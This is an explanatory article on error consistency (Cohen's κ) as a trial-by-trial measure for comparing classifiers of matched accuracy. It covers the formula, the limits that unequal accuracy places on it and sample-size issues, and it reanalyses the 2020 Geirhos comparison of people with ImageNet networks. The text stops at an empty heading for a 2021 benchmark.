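# Error consistency between neural networks of matched accuracy

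## What equal accuracy leaves open

Error consistency measures whether two classifiers make their mistakes on the same inputs. A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. It can be a program that sorts photographs by the object in them, or a person doing the same job. People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of a test set that it labels correctly. The test set consists of inputs that the classifier did not see in training and whose correct labels the examiner already knows. Each input shown to one classifier and scored correct or incorrect is a trial.

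Two classifiers have matched accuracy when they are correct on the same, or nearly the same, share of a test set. They can still fail on quite different inputs, because accuracy depends only on how many inputs a classifier gets right, not on which ones. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and psychology have therefore compared errors trial by trial.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

Much of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs arranged by the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the subset that became standard, which organisers assembled for an annual contest that began in 2010. Its 1,000 classes have been fixed since 2012. Of these, 120 are dog breeds, and no class contains another. The subset has 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000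 for validation and 100,000 for testing, each with one label. The organisers withheld the test labels, so researchers usually report accuracy on the validation images, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024).

Every entrant trained on the same images and took the same test, and the contest could rank them all by top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label is not among a system's five guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rates as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 for the neural network AlexNet, and 2.25% in 2017. A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on the same task.

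In 2014 two networks of different design, GoogLeNet and VGG, had error rates of 6.7% and 7.3%, or about 6,700 and 7,300 failures on 100,000 test images. These rates are compatible with VGG failing on all of GoogLeNet's 6,700 images and about 600 more, or with it failing on 7,300 images that GoogLeNet got right.

### One hundred images

Suppose classifiers A and B see the same 100 images and each labels 75 correctly, so each makes 25 errors. The table gives three of the possible cases.

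| Errors in common | Both right | Exactly one right | Same outcome (both right or both wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | 56 | 38 | 62 |
| 25 | 75 | 0 | 100 |

The middle row is roughly what chance produces. If B's errors are independent of A's, B will fail on about a quarter of the 25 images that A gets wrong, or about 6.25 images. The top and bottom rows are the limits, which *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) derives for any pair of accuracies. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, the share of trials with the same outcome must lie between |p₁ + p₂ − 1| and 1 − |p₁ − p₂|. For two classifiers at 75%, the limits are 50% and 100%.

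The difference matters when A and B are used together. If they have no errors in common, at least one of them is right on every image, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers would score 100%. If they share all 25 errors, choosing between them gains nothing. This is why Geirhos and colleagues remark that ensembles, which pool the answers of several models, benefit from models whose errors are independent.

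The same rule shows why agreement between two good classifiers is weak evidence that they work alike. If both are 95% accurate, they must have the same outcome on at least 90 images in 100, however differently they work. Almost all of the information is then in the few errors. Geirhos and colleagues chose the name "error consistency" for that reason, although the measure counts shared successes too. The measure, written κ, corrects the observed agreement for the agreement expected from the two accuracies alone, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means errors on exactly the same images.

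Scoring trials only as correct or incorrect discards which wrong answer a model gave. If model A labels a photograph of a husky as a wolf and model B labels it as a sled, the trial counts as agreement because both are wrong. Whether two models give the same wrong answer has to be measured separately.

### How matched networks can come apart

A neural network computes a label by passing its input through layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in this arithmetic are the network's weights, and training changes them over many labelled examples until the outputs fit the labels. The training pipeline consists of the data, the architecture (how the layers connect), the training objective, the settings and the random seed. The random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing only the seed still produces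 a different network, because training starts from different weights and adjusts them differently. Geirhos and colleagues cite earlier work in which copies of one model that differed only in seed often had substantially different internals, and they leave the reason as an open question.

The choice of test set partly determines whether such differences show up in behaviour. A test set is in-distribution when it comes from the same source as the training data. ImageNet's validation images are close to this, since the organisers gathered them from search engines and had paid workers check them, as they had done for the training images. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on.

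A classifier that relies on an object's outline and one that relies on its surface texture may agree on almost all ordinary photographs, because the two cues nearly always indicate the same label. An image that combines the outline of one object with the texture of another could reveal the difference. Geirhos and colleagues used such images, along with silhouettes and line drawings, because they thought artificial stimuli can show how a system works when natural ones do not. Neuroscientists, for example, had learned a good deal about the visual system from plain bars that no animal sees in nature.

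### Predicting single responses

The idea of examining responses one at a time predates modern neural networks. It comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive and report. David Green was a professor in an MIT group that studied how people detect faint signals. In *Signal Detection by Human Observers*, Swets, Branneman and colleagues describe the group's aim as extending a detection theory modelled on statistical decision theory beyond the simple auditory and visual tasks where researchers first tried it.

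In a 1964 paper on the consistency of auditory judgments, Green called for a "molecular psychophysics". According to Geirhos and colleagues, he argued that a model of perception should predict a person's response to each stimulus. A model that predicts only the proportion of correct responses, or an average over many people, meets a lower standard, which Green called "molar". He also expected accuracy to stop being a good criterion for comparing models once they had improved enough.

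A later experiment on hearing illustrates what the molecular approach can add. Oberfeld, Stahn and Kuta (2014), in *Why Do Forward Maskers Affect Auditory Intensity Discrimination?*, asked seven listeners which of two brief tones was louder. In some conditions another tone, called a masker, came just before each of the two, and the listeners were supposed to ignore it. Maskers make people much less accurate at this task. A masker might lower accuracy by making the listener's impression of the tone that follows noisier, or by adding its own loudness to the listener's judgment.

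To separate the two, the experimenters varied the level of every tone at random on each trial and related those levels to each response. For most listeners and conditions, a louder masker in one interval made the listener more likely to choose that interval. The maskers added only a little noise. The weight listeners gave the maskers relative to the targets accounted for 72% of the variance in how much their performance dropped. Most of the drop seems to have occurred because the masker's loudness influenced listeners' choices.

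Trial-by-trial data rule out some explanations that accuracy alone cannot, but more than one may remain. This limit also applies to neural networks. In the listening experiment, a masker might have made the target itself seem louder, or the listener might have mixed the two loudnesses when deciding. Both would produce the same pattern of responses, and Oberfeld and colleagues say their analysis cannot tell them apart.

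Green's standard became relevant to machine vision when networks began to match people at object recognition and some researchers proposed them as models of human sight. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reviews that proposal and argues for distinguishing statistical tools from computational models. High accuracy may be all that a user wants from a tool that sorts photographs, but in a model of how people see, it matters a great deal which photographs the network gets wrong.

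### Decision rules and strategies

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish a decision rule from a strategy. A decision rule is the mapping from inputs to outputs, and a strategy is the algorithm that produces the outputs. Their example is sorting. Quicksort picks one item from a list, divides the rest into those that belong before it and those that belong after, and repeats this on each part. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half and merges them in order. Both return the same result for any list of numbers, so they share a decision rule but use different strategies. A procedure that shuffles the list at random will usually return something else, so its output alone is enough to show that it is not sorting.

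Similar errors are a necessary but not sufficient condition for a shared strategy. Two classifiers that run the same algorithm without noise must give the same answers, so they make the same errors. Different errors are therefore evidence against a shared strategy, even between systems as physically different as a brain and a computer chip. Identical errors are consistent with a shared strategy, but different algorithms can also produce the same output, as Quicksort and Mergesort do.

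In its informal introduction, the paper departs from this and treats any agreement beyond chance as a sign of "similar strategies", which is more than its own definitions support. It is safer to conclude only that agreement beyond chance has some common cause, which may lie outside the classifiers. Some images may simply be hard. The experimental procedure could also be a cause. People tire, so if every participant saw the images in the same order, their late errors would coincide for that reason alone. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend a fresh random order for each person.

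Wrong labels are a third possible cause, and on ImageNet not a small one. Errors are scored against the recorded label, so when that label is wrong, two classifiers that both name the object correctly are counted as sharing an error. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 bad labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. They also found that a third of the images fit more than one class. The organisers had split the validation and test images at random from one pool, so chance can hardly explain the gap between 5 in 1,500 and 12 in 100. A stricter standard for correct labels probably explains much of it.

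New labels can also give different accuracies to two models that tied on the old ones. With the corrected labels, Volkov and colleagues measured accuracies up to 1.2% higher for models trained in the ordinary way on labelled images, and 5–6% higher for large language models that accept images.

The problem is worse when researchers choose images because models misclassify them, since this also selects for images with wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines one such benchmark, drawn partly from ImageNet. Among the errors of the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% were on images that the relabelling or the study's automated judges had flagged as mislabeled. Some of what looks like a common weakness in the best models is therefore probably due to wrong labels.

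How much real networks agree has to be measured, and early comparisons found high agreement. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen standard networks and found that their errors were highly consistent with one another but barely more consistent with people's errors than chance would predict. As Geirhos and colleagues note, Horia Mania and colleagues had reported in 2019 that different models behave very similarly on the ImageNet test set. Low consistency between networks appears when their training differs enough, when the test data change, or when researchers exclude the inputs that every network gets right or wrong.

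The evidence comes from comparing networks with people who labelled the same images, comparing pairs of networks whose training differs in one or many choices, and retraining copies of a single model on changed data. Studies of language models also examine which wrong answer each model gives, and comparisons of internal activations test whether networks with similar activations make similar errors.

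## How error consistency is calculated, and its limits

The psychologist Jacob Cohen published the formula for error consistency in 1960 as a measure of how well two judges agree when they sort the same cases into categories, as two doctors might sort biopsies into benign and malignant. Geirhos and colleagues adapted it to classifiers by using only two categories, correct and incorrect.

### From counts to κ

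Both classifiers have to respond to the same inputs. Suppose A and B each label the same 160 images and each get 120 right, an accuracy of 75%. Their outcomes might combine as follows.

| | B correct | B incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| A incorrect | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 40 | 160 |

The observed overlap is the share of images on which A and B are both right or both wrong. They are both right on 100 of the 160 images and both wrong on 20, so the observed overlap is 120/160, or 0.75.

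The expected overlap is what two independent classifiers with these accuracies would reach on average. Independent means that knowing whether A was right on an image gives no information about whether B was. With accuracies p₁ and p₂, two independent classifiers are both right with probability p₁p₂ and both wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so

expected overlap = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If A and B are each correct on 75% of the images and their errors are independent, the expected proportion of images that both get right or both get wrong is 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625. Chance alone would therefore give them the same outcome on about 100 of the 160 images, and they actually have the same outcome on 120.

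Error consistency is the excess over chance as a fraction of the largest excess possible:

κ = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap).

For A and B, κ = (0.75 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625) = 0.33. They agree on 20 more images than expected by chance, where the maximum possible is 60 more.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, rewrite the formula in terms of r, the share of inputs that both classifiers get right:

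κ = 2(r − p₁p₂) / (p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂).

Once the two accuracies are fixed, r determines every other cell of the table, so κ depends only on r. The difference r − p₁p₂ is the covariance of the two sets of outcomes, which is positive when the classifiers tend to succeed on the same inputs. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) therefore treats κ as a measure of whether inputs that are hard for people are also hard for a model. When the accuracies are equal, κ equals the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two sets of outcomes, coded as ones and zeros. When the accuracies differ, κ is closer to zero than the correlation is.

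Some models refuse to answer or give an answer that cannot be matched to any option. Athreya and Malladi leave out these trials, which make up at most 6 of 80 silhouettes for any one model. They reason that a refusal reflects how well a model follows instructions, not how it sees. Scoring refusals as errors would also raise κ whenever a model happened to refuse on images that people find difficult.

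### Error inconsistency

A simpler measure is error inconsistency, d, the share of inputs on which exactly one of the two classifiers is correct. It equals 1 minus the observed overlap. In the example, exactly one of A and B is correct on 40 of the 160 images, so d is 0.25.

Independent classifiers also split on some inputs. One of them is right and the other wrong with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁), which is the same quantity as 1 minus the expected overlap. κ is therefore 1 minus the ratio of the actual d to the d that chance would produce. When both classifiers have the same accuracy p, chance gives a d of 2p(1 − p), and the relation is

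κ = 1 − d / (2p(1 − p)).

For A and B, κ is 1 − 0.25/0.375, which is 0.33 again.

Among pairs with the same accuracy, d and κ give the same ranking. Across accuracies they can differ greatly, because more accurate classifiers make fewer errors to disagree on. In the next table, d stays at 0.10 and only the accuracy changes.

| Accuracy of both classifiers | d expected by chance | Share of each one's errors that the other also makes | κ when d = 0.10 |
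|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.48 | 87.5% | 0.79 |
| 75% | 0.375 | 80% | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 50% | 0.44 |
| 95% | 0.095 | 0% | −0.05 |

A d of 0.10 means that the two classifiers fail on nearly the same inputs if both are 60% accurate, but that they have no errors in common if both are 95% accurate. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a study reports d without the accuracies. d may also fall from one generation of networks to the next only because the newer networks make fewer mistakes.

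### Limits set by the two accuracies

κ still depends on accuracy after the correction for chance, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. The two accuracies limit the overlap, and therefore κ. Klein, Meyen and colleagues warn in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) that κ is straightforward to interpret only when the accuracies are well matched.

They add that classifiers of equal accuracy can have any κ from −1 to 1, but −1 is possible only when both are correct exactly half the time. At an accuracy p above 50%, the lowest possible κ is −(1 − p)/p, which occurs when the two classifiers share no errors. This minimum is −0.33 at 75% accuracy and −0.11 at 90%, so a slightly negative κ between two accurate classifiers can mean that their errors overlap as little as possible.

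When the accuracies differ, the upper limit falls too. In the silhouette experiment that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, people averaged 75% correct, and the text of the paper gives 54% for the networks. With these accuracies, a person and a network must have different outcomes on at least 21% of the images, so their overlap cannot exceed 0.79. The expected overlap is 0.52, so κ cannot exceed (0.79 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.56. It reaches this limit when the network succeeds only on images that the person also got right.

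The true limit in that experiment was probably even lower. The accuracies the paper lists for the sixteen networks average 45%, so the 54% in the text looks like a typo with the digits swapped. At 45% accuracy, κ cannot exceed about 0.43.

Verbal scales for κ do not account for such limits. On Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as fair agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. A person with 75% accuracy and a network with 54% cannot reach "substantial". *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score* (Safak, 2020) calls these guidelines arbitrary.

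Calculating the maximum possible κ requires both classifiers' accuracies, not just their expected overlap. Two classifiers that are each 60% accurate have an expected overlap of 0.52, and their κ can reach 1. A pair with unequal accuracies can have the same expected overlap but a lower maximum κ.

The range of possible κ values narrows to 0 as one classifier's accuracy approaches 100%. If B is right on every image, A and B agree exactly where A is right, so the observed overlap equals A's accuracy, p₁. The expected overlap is p₁ × 1 + (1 − p₁) × 0, which is also p₁. The numerator of κ is therefore 0, whatever A's accuracy. The same holds if B is wrong on every image. If both classifiers are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero and κ is undefined.

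Near-perfect classifiers are almost as uninformative. If a person is 75% accurate and a network is 99% accurate, κ cannot exceed 0.06, so a value of 0.05 would look like chance even though it is close to the maximum for this pair. This is a ceiling effect, and the corresponding problem near zero accuracy is a floor effect. Ceiling effects matter most for networks that outperform people. Klein and colleagues point out that such a network may receive a lower κ because it is more accurate, even if it processes images in much the same way.

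Wolff and colleagues calculated how severe this trade-off is on model-vs-human, a benchmark in which people and networks label the same distorted images. For each possible number of correct answers, they worked out which images a hypothetical model should get right to maximise its average κ with the human participants. These are always the images that the most people labelled correctly, after weighting for each person's accuracy. The highest average κ any model could reach is 0.674, and only with an accuracy of about 67%. As accuracy approaches 100%, the highest possible κ approaches 0.

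The same calculation shows that a model can, mathematically, be more consistent with people than they are with one another. Inter-human consistency on this benchmark averages 0.43, well below 0.674. Each person makes some errors that nobody else makes. A model that followed the majority would avoid most of these errors, so it would agree with each person better than two people typically agree with each other.

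Researchers can calculate κ between a model and a group of people in more than one way. Geirhos and colleagues calculate κ between the model and each person separately, then average the results. Athreya and Malladi calculate a single κ between the model and the share of people who got each image right. For the 45 models and ten people in their study, the two methods gave values that never differed by more than 0.013, so the choice probably matters little when the people have similar accuracies.

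### Reading κ as a probability of copying

Klein and colleagues also show that when A and B are equally accurate, κ can be interpreted as the probability that B copies whether A was right or wrong. On each trial, B copies A's outcome with probability c, and otherwise B's outcome is independent of A's. The two always agree when B copies, and they agree at the expected rate, e, when it does not, so the observed overlap is c + (1 − c)e. Subtracting e leaves c(1 − e), and dividing by 1 − e leaves c. In the worked example, A and B behave as if B copied A's outcome on a third of the images and answered independently on the rest.

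When the accuracies differ, a correction factor f enters:

κ = c × f, where f = 2p₁(1 − p₁) / (p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂).

Here p₁ is the accuracy of the classifier whose outcomes the other one copies, and p₂ is the overall accuracy of the copier. The factor f is 1 when the accuracies are equal, and otherwise depends on which classifier does the copying. For example, if a person is 75% accurate, a network is 54% accurate and κ is 0.30, two descriptions fit the same data. Either the network copies the person, with an f of 0.78 and a copying probability of 0.38, or the person copies the network, with an f of 1.04 and a copying probability of 0.29.

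The copying model also explains the upper limit on κ. A network with 54% accuracy can copy a person with 75% accuracy on at most 72% of trials. At that rate, the copied answers alone make the network correct on 54% of all trials (0.72 × 0.75), so it must be wrong on all the remaining trials. Multiplying 0.72 by 0.78 gives 0.56, the limit derived earlier from the overlap.

The only other case in which f is 1 is when the copied classifier is right on exactly half the trials. κ then equals the copying probability, whatever the copier's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend using images that people get right about half the time when comparing people with networks of different accuracies. This makes κ easier to interpret but does not remove its upper limit. A network at 90% accuracy can copy at most 20% of the outcomes of a person at 50%, so κ for that pair cannot exceed 0.2.

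Copying is only one way to interpret κ, because quite different processes can produce the same counts. Suppose that A and B both get 80 of the 160 images in the worked example right because those images are very easy. On the other 80, each is right half the time, independently of the other. On average, both will be right on 20 of these hard images, both will be wrong on 20, and they will split on 40. Adding the 80 easy images gives 100 jointly right, 20 jointly wrong and 40 split, the same counts as in the first table. κ is therefore 0.33, even though A and B have only their success on the easy images in common, and it drops to 0 if the researcher removes those images.

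The mix of easy and hard images in a test set can raise or lower κ, so values from different test sets are not directly comparable, even for the same pair of networks.

### How many trials are enough

κ can depend on very few images. With 160 images and an accuracy of 95%, each classifier makes 8 errors. Every error that the two make on the same image, instead of on separate images, raises κ by 0.13. At 75% accuracy each makes 40 errors, and each additional shared error raises κ by only 0.03.

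To address part of this problem, Geirhos and colleagues simulated about 88 million pairs of independent classifiers with different accuracies to measure how far κ varies from zero by chance. For two independent classifiers with 75% accuracy, the standard large-sample formula puts 95% of κ values within about 0.15 of zero with 160 trials, and within about 0.05 with 1,280 trials. A κ of 0.10 is therefore consistent with chance if there were 160 trials, but is clear evidence of some relationship if there were 1,280.

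A range around zero helps to decide whether a κ differs from chance, but it does not give the precision of a κ of 0.4 or show whether 0.4 differs from 0.3. For that, Klein and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard method of estimating uncertainty by resampling the data. From an experiment with N trials, they draw N trials at random with replacement, keeping both classifiers' outcomes on each trial together, and calculate κ for the new set. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the κ values as the confidence interval. For the worked example, the large-sample formula gives an interval from about 0.17 to 0.50, and a bootstrap should give a similar one.

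Before an experiment there are no data to resample, so researchers simulate them with the copying model. They choose two accuracies, a κ and a number of trials, then generate outcomes by letting one classifier copy the other at the rate needed to produce that κ. The spread of κ across many simulated experiments shows how precise the real experiment would be. With a true κ of 0.5 and equal accuracies, the confidence interval is still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, which is roughly the whole gap between people and networks in a large 2021 comparison. When Klein and colleagues, who reported this width, re-analysed published rankings of networks, many of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

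Adding trials narrows the interval slowly, because its width falls with the square root of the number of trials. At 75% accuracy, 1,000 trials give an interval about 0.12 wide, and an interval of 0.1 takes about 1,500. According to the large-sample formula, two classifiers at 95% accuracy need about four times as many trials as two at 75% for the same precision.

Small experiments also give κ values that are too low on average when accuracy is near 100%. A classifier with 95% accuracy makes one error in 20 trials. About 36% of bootstrap samples leave that trial out, and in those samples the classifier appears perfect and κ is 0 or undefined.

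Klein and colleagues advise researchers to collect at least 1,000 trials per classifier and to aim for an accuracy of around 75%, staying below 90%. The 1,000 trials are a rule of thumb that balances precision against what is feasible in an experiment with people. An accuracy near 75% is also common practice in psychophysics, because people lose motivation when a task is too hard. This target conflicts somewhat with their suggestion to use images that people get right half the time. 75% is more practical if the networks are about as accurate as the people, but there is a better case for 50% if the networks vary widely in accuracy.

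Two models can have overlapping confidence intervals and still differ reliably. As Athreya and Malladi note, all the models in a comparison are usually tested on the same images, so an unusual selection of images tends to shift all their scores together. Bootstrapping the difference between the two models' κ values is the better test. Resampling the images still covers only one source of uncertainty. Other participants, or copies of the network trained from other random seeds, might give different results on the same images.

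### Rescaling κ between its limits

Safak proposes to correct κ for the limits that the two classifiers' accuracies place on it. He objects that κ penalises disagreement that the classifiers could not have avoided. If one classifier is right on 70% of trials and the other on 50%, and they agree as much as these accuracies allow, κ is 0.6. Two classifiers that are right on the same 50% of trials also agree as much as possible, but their κ is 1.

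His centralised agreement score measures how far the observed overlap has moved from chance towards the nearest limit. Above chance, the score is

(observed − expected) / (maximum − expected),

and below chance it is

−(expected − observed) / (expected − minimum).

The rescaled score is 0 at chance, 1 at the greatest overlap that the accuracies allow and −1 at the least. For a person at 75% and a network at 54% with an observed overlap of 0.70, κ is 0.38 and the rescaled score is 0.67. When two classifiers have equal accuracy, rescaling leaves positive values unchanged, because κ can already reach 1, but it can change negative values. For example, two classifiers at 75% with no errors in common have a κ of −0.33 and a rescaled score of −1.

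Cohen considered the problem in 1960 and was not persuaded that κ should change. He argued that forced disagreement has the same bad consequences as any other, "in short, it is disagreement". Whether this is a good reply depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the goal is to replace a person with a network, every image on which they differ matters, including those where they differ because the network is less accurate. There is more reason to set the difference in accuracy aside when the goal is to learn whether the two find the same images difficult.

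Rescaling also creates a practical problem because it widens the range of the score without adding information. Suppose a network makes one error on 160 images and a person makes 40. The rescaled score is 1 if the person also failed on the network's one bad image and −1 if not, so the result depends entirely on one trial.

Klein and colleagues prefer the copying probability because they find it easier to interpret. The two corrections can give very different results. For the person at 75% and the network at 54% with a κ of 0.30, Safak's score is 0.53, while the copying probability is 0.38 or 0.29. Plain κ is still the most widely used version, so the simplest safeguard is to compare classifiers of similar accuracy and report both accuracies next to κ.

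### What κ leaves out

κ depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so in the worked example it would be 0.33 whether A and B chose the same wrong label on all 20 of their shared errors or on none. Athreya and Malladi therefore report a second score, the share of images on which a model gives the most common human answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. When most people give the same wrong answer for an image, a model scores higher on this measure by giving that answer than by giving the correct one.

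κ also leaves out confidence. A network usually produces a probability for each label, and the researcher scores only the label with the highest one. A network that prefers "dog" to "wolf" by 51% to 49% has the same outcome as a network that prefers it by 99% to 1%. Conversely, two networks with almost identical probabilities can have different outcomes if one falls just on either side of an even split. A low κ may therefore come partly from close calls that a different random seed would have reversed.

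People also make accidental errors, such as when they lose concentration or press the wrong key. These errors fall more or less at random across the images and pull κ towards zero, as a real difference in strategy would. Wolff and colleagues expect the problem to grow when people have longer to look at each image, because they then make fewer mistakes and a larger share of them are accidental. A person who labelled the same images twice would probably not reach a κ of 1 between the two sets of answers. Studies therefore usually judge a network's consistency with people against inter-human consistency, the κ that people reach with one another.

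## Humans and ImageNet networks on the same images

In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency to compare people with 16 standard networks trained on ImageNet. The human responses came from two earlier experiments led by Geirhos. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as car, dog or chair.

### The 2020 experiment

The experimenters made three of the four image sets from ordinary pictures of objects on a white background. They made 1,280 cue-conflict images by giving each object the surface texture of a different picture, and they counted an answer as correct only if it named the category of the outline. They made 160 edge images with an edge detector, which leaves something like a line drawing, and 160 silhouettes by filling the outline with black. Ten people labelled each of these sets, but only two labelled the fourth,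 which consisted of unaltered ImageNet photographs.

The sixteen networks came from a public collection and ranged from AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner, to much deeper designs. They had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes rather than the 16 categories, so Geirhos and colleagues averaged each network's probabilities over all the classes in a category, such as all the dog breeds. None had trained on cue-conflict images, line drawings or silhouettes.

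On the cue-conflict images, the average κ was 0.331 between two people, 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, and 0.080 between a person and AlexNet. The person-network values were also close to zero on the edge images. In all three altered sets, the networks agreed with one another more than people did.

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether networks that do better on ImageNet make more human-like errors. There was some reason to expect this, because other researchers had found that such networks better predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex. For each image set, they fitted a straight line relating each network's κ with people to its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. On the cue-conflict and edge images the line was flat, and accuracy explained less than 1% of the variation in κ. On silhouettes κ rose with accuracy, which explained 25% of the variation. On the unaltered photographs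 κ fell as accuracy rose, and accuracy explained 21% of the variation.

These fits treat each person-network pair as a separate data point, which gives 160 points for each altered set. But there were only sixteen networks, and the ten κ values for each network are not independent. The p-value of about 10⁻¹¹ for silhouettes therefore overstates how certain the trend is.

### CORnet-S

The experiment included a seventeenth network, CORnet-S, whose developers had designed it to resemble the brain. It is recurrent, so signals pass through some of its layers repeatedly, whereas signals in a feedforward network such as ResNet-50 pass through each layer once. The developers had tested hundreds of designs on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the primate brain. Brain-Score measures, among other things, how well a network's internal activity predicts the firing of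 neurons in an animal looking at the same images. The developers called CORnet-S the "current best model of the primate ventral visual stream", the brain pathway that handles object recognition.

On the cue-conflict images, CORnet-S had an average κ of 0.066 with people, slightly below the averages for ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Its highest κ with any person was lower than the lowest κ between any two people, while its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711. Despite its recurrence and high Brain-Score, CORnet-S was no closer to people in its errors than ResNet-50 and AlexNet were. Geirhos and colleagues found at most a weak relationship between κ with people and the individual Brain-Score measures.

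These networks can be compared fairly because CORnet-S and ResNet-50 each classified 18% of the cue-conflict images correctly, and AlexNet 19%. But the order of their κ values is weak evidence of real differences, because chance alone can move κ by about 0.03 in either direction for one person and one network at these accuracies.

It is less clear whether the result undermines the claim for CORnet-S. In the reviews NeurIPS published with the paper, one reviewer objected that Brain-Score is based mainly on the activity inside a network, while κ is based only on its final answers. A network could therefore lead on Brain-Score and do badly on κ. The reviewer also pointed out that the "current best" network is not necessarily a good one.

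### Unequal accuracy

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks "very likely" use different strategies. The same reviewer doubted that the data could support this, because the people were far more accurate than the networks. The cue-conflict images were meant to be easy for people and hard for networks. A large difference in accuracy lowers the highest κ a pair can reach, and two people are usually much closer in accuracy than a person and a network.

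The paper's supplementary material lists the accuracy of every person and network on the three altered sets. The next table gives the averages and the upper limit on κ that follows from them.

| Image set | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of the sixteen networks | Upper limit on κ | κ with people as ImageNet accuracy rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 78% | 18% | 0.12 | No change |
| Edges | 87% | 23% | 0.08 | No change |
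| Silhouettes | 75% | 45% | 0.42 | Rises |
| Unaltered photographs | about 96% | about 96% | close to 1 | Falls |

On the cue-conflict images, the difference in accuracy between a typical network and a typical person limits their κ to at most 0.12, whichever images the network gets right. κ is 0.331 for two people and 0.068 for a person and ResNet-50. Of this 0.26 gap, 0.21 lies above the limit, so unequal accuracy makes about four-fifths of the gap unavoidable.

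The rest of the gap is also hard to interpret. ResNet-50 was right on about 230 of the 1,280 images. Its κ of 0.068 with people means that the average person was right on about 208 of those 230, where independent errors would have given about 179. That is 57% of the way from 179 to the maximum of 230. People also differ in accuracy, from 62% to 86% on this set, which limits the κ between two people to about 0.77 on average. Their actual κ of 0.331 is 43% of that limit. By this measure, ResNet-50 agrees with people at least as well as they agree with one another.

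The calculation doesn't establish that ResNet-50 sees as people do. It depends on about 50 images, and the 230 that the network got right may be the easiest ones for anybody. But the contrast between 0.068 and 0.331 can't show that the two differ either. Accuracy is better evidence of a difference on these images, since people mostly named the outline and the networks mostly did not. A separate analysis in the paper also found that ResNet-50 tends to answer by texture. People and the network do classify differently, but this was known before anyone calculated κ.

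The edge images are even less informative. At these accuracies, κ cannot exceed 0.08, and two independent classifiers tested on 160 images would have a κ within about 0.06 of zero 95% of the time. A value near zero was therefore almost certain, whether or not people and networks find the same line drawings hard.

Silhouettes are a better test, because a limit of 0.42 leaves room for substantial agreement. People and networks also came closest on this set, as the reviewer noted. Differences in accuracy may still explain much of the upward trend. SqueezeNet, a small network, was the least accurate on silhouettes. It got 24% right, which limits its κ with a typical person to 0.19, while ResNet-152 got 56% right and could have reached 0.59. SqueezeNet is also one of the weakest of the sixteen networks on ImageNet, so κ could rise with ImageNet accuracy simply because the better networks had higher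 limits on κ.

People and networks had matched accuracy only on the unaltered photographs. Geirhos and colleagues seem to have added this set in response to the reviews, and several reviewers then raised their scores. The set had only two participants, so inter-human consistency comes from a single pair. Both groups made errors on only about 4% of images, so κ depends on very few trials. The downward trend could be a ceiling effect, since a network that is 99% accurate cannot have a κ above 0.39 with a person who is 96% accurate.

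### Other objections to "different strategies"

Another reviewer considered the comparison unfair because people see outlines and silhouettes throughout their lives, while the networks had not been trained on any. The low κ values are still valid for networks with this training history, but they may be weak evidence of what the same networks could learn.

Geirhos and colleagues ran a small test of this by comparing networks trained on different amounts of Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which each photograph has the style of a painting, so that texture no longer reveals the category. They measured each network's shape bias, which is roughly how often it classifies by outline when outline and texture conflict. Networks with a shape bias of 20.5%, 21.4%, 34.7% and 81.4% had a κ with people of 0.066, 0.068, 0.098 and 0.195 on the cue-conflict images. Different training data can thus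 nearly triple κ. Some of the increase must come from accuracy, because a network has to get at least 27% of the images right before its κ with a typical person can reach 0.195.

A further objection is to the word "strategy", because κ could also be low if people and networks recognised objects in much the same way but differed in some early step, such as how they represent colour. That difference alone could make different images difficult for them, and κ does not show at which stage it arises.

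Ten people with normal sight had a κ of only 0.331 with one another, though most researchers would assume that they recognise objects in broadly the same way. Classifiers that share a strategy can evidently have a κ well below 1 if they are noisy or have different experience. Low κ between people and networks therefore suggests a difference in strategy only if it is lower than κ between people by more than unequal accuracy would explain. The 2020 data do not establish that for the cue-conflict or edge images.

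### The 2021 benchmark

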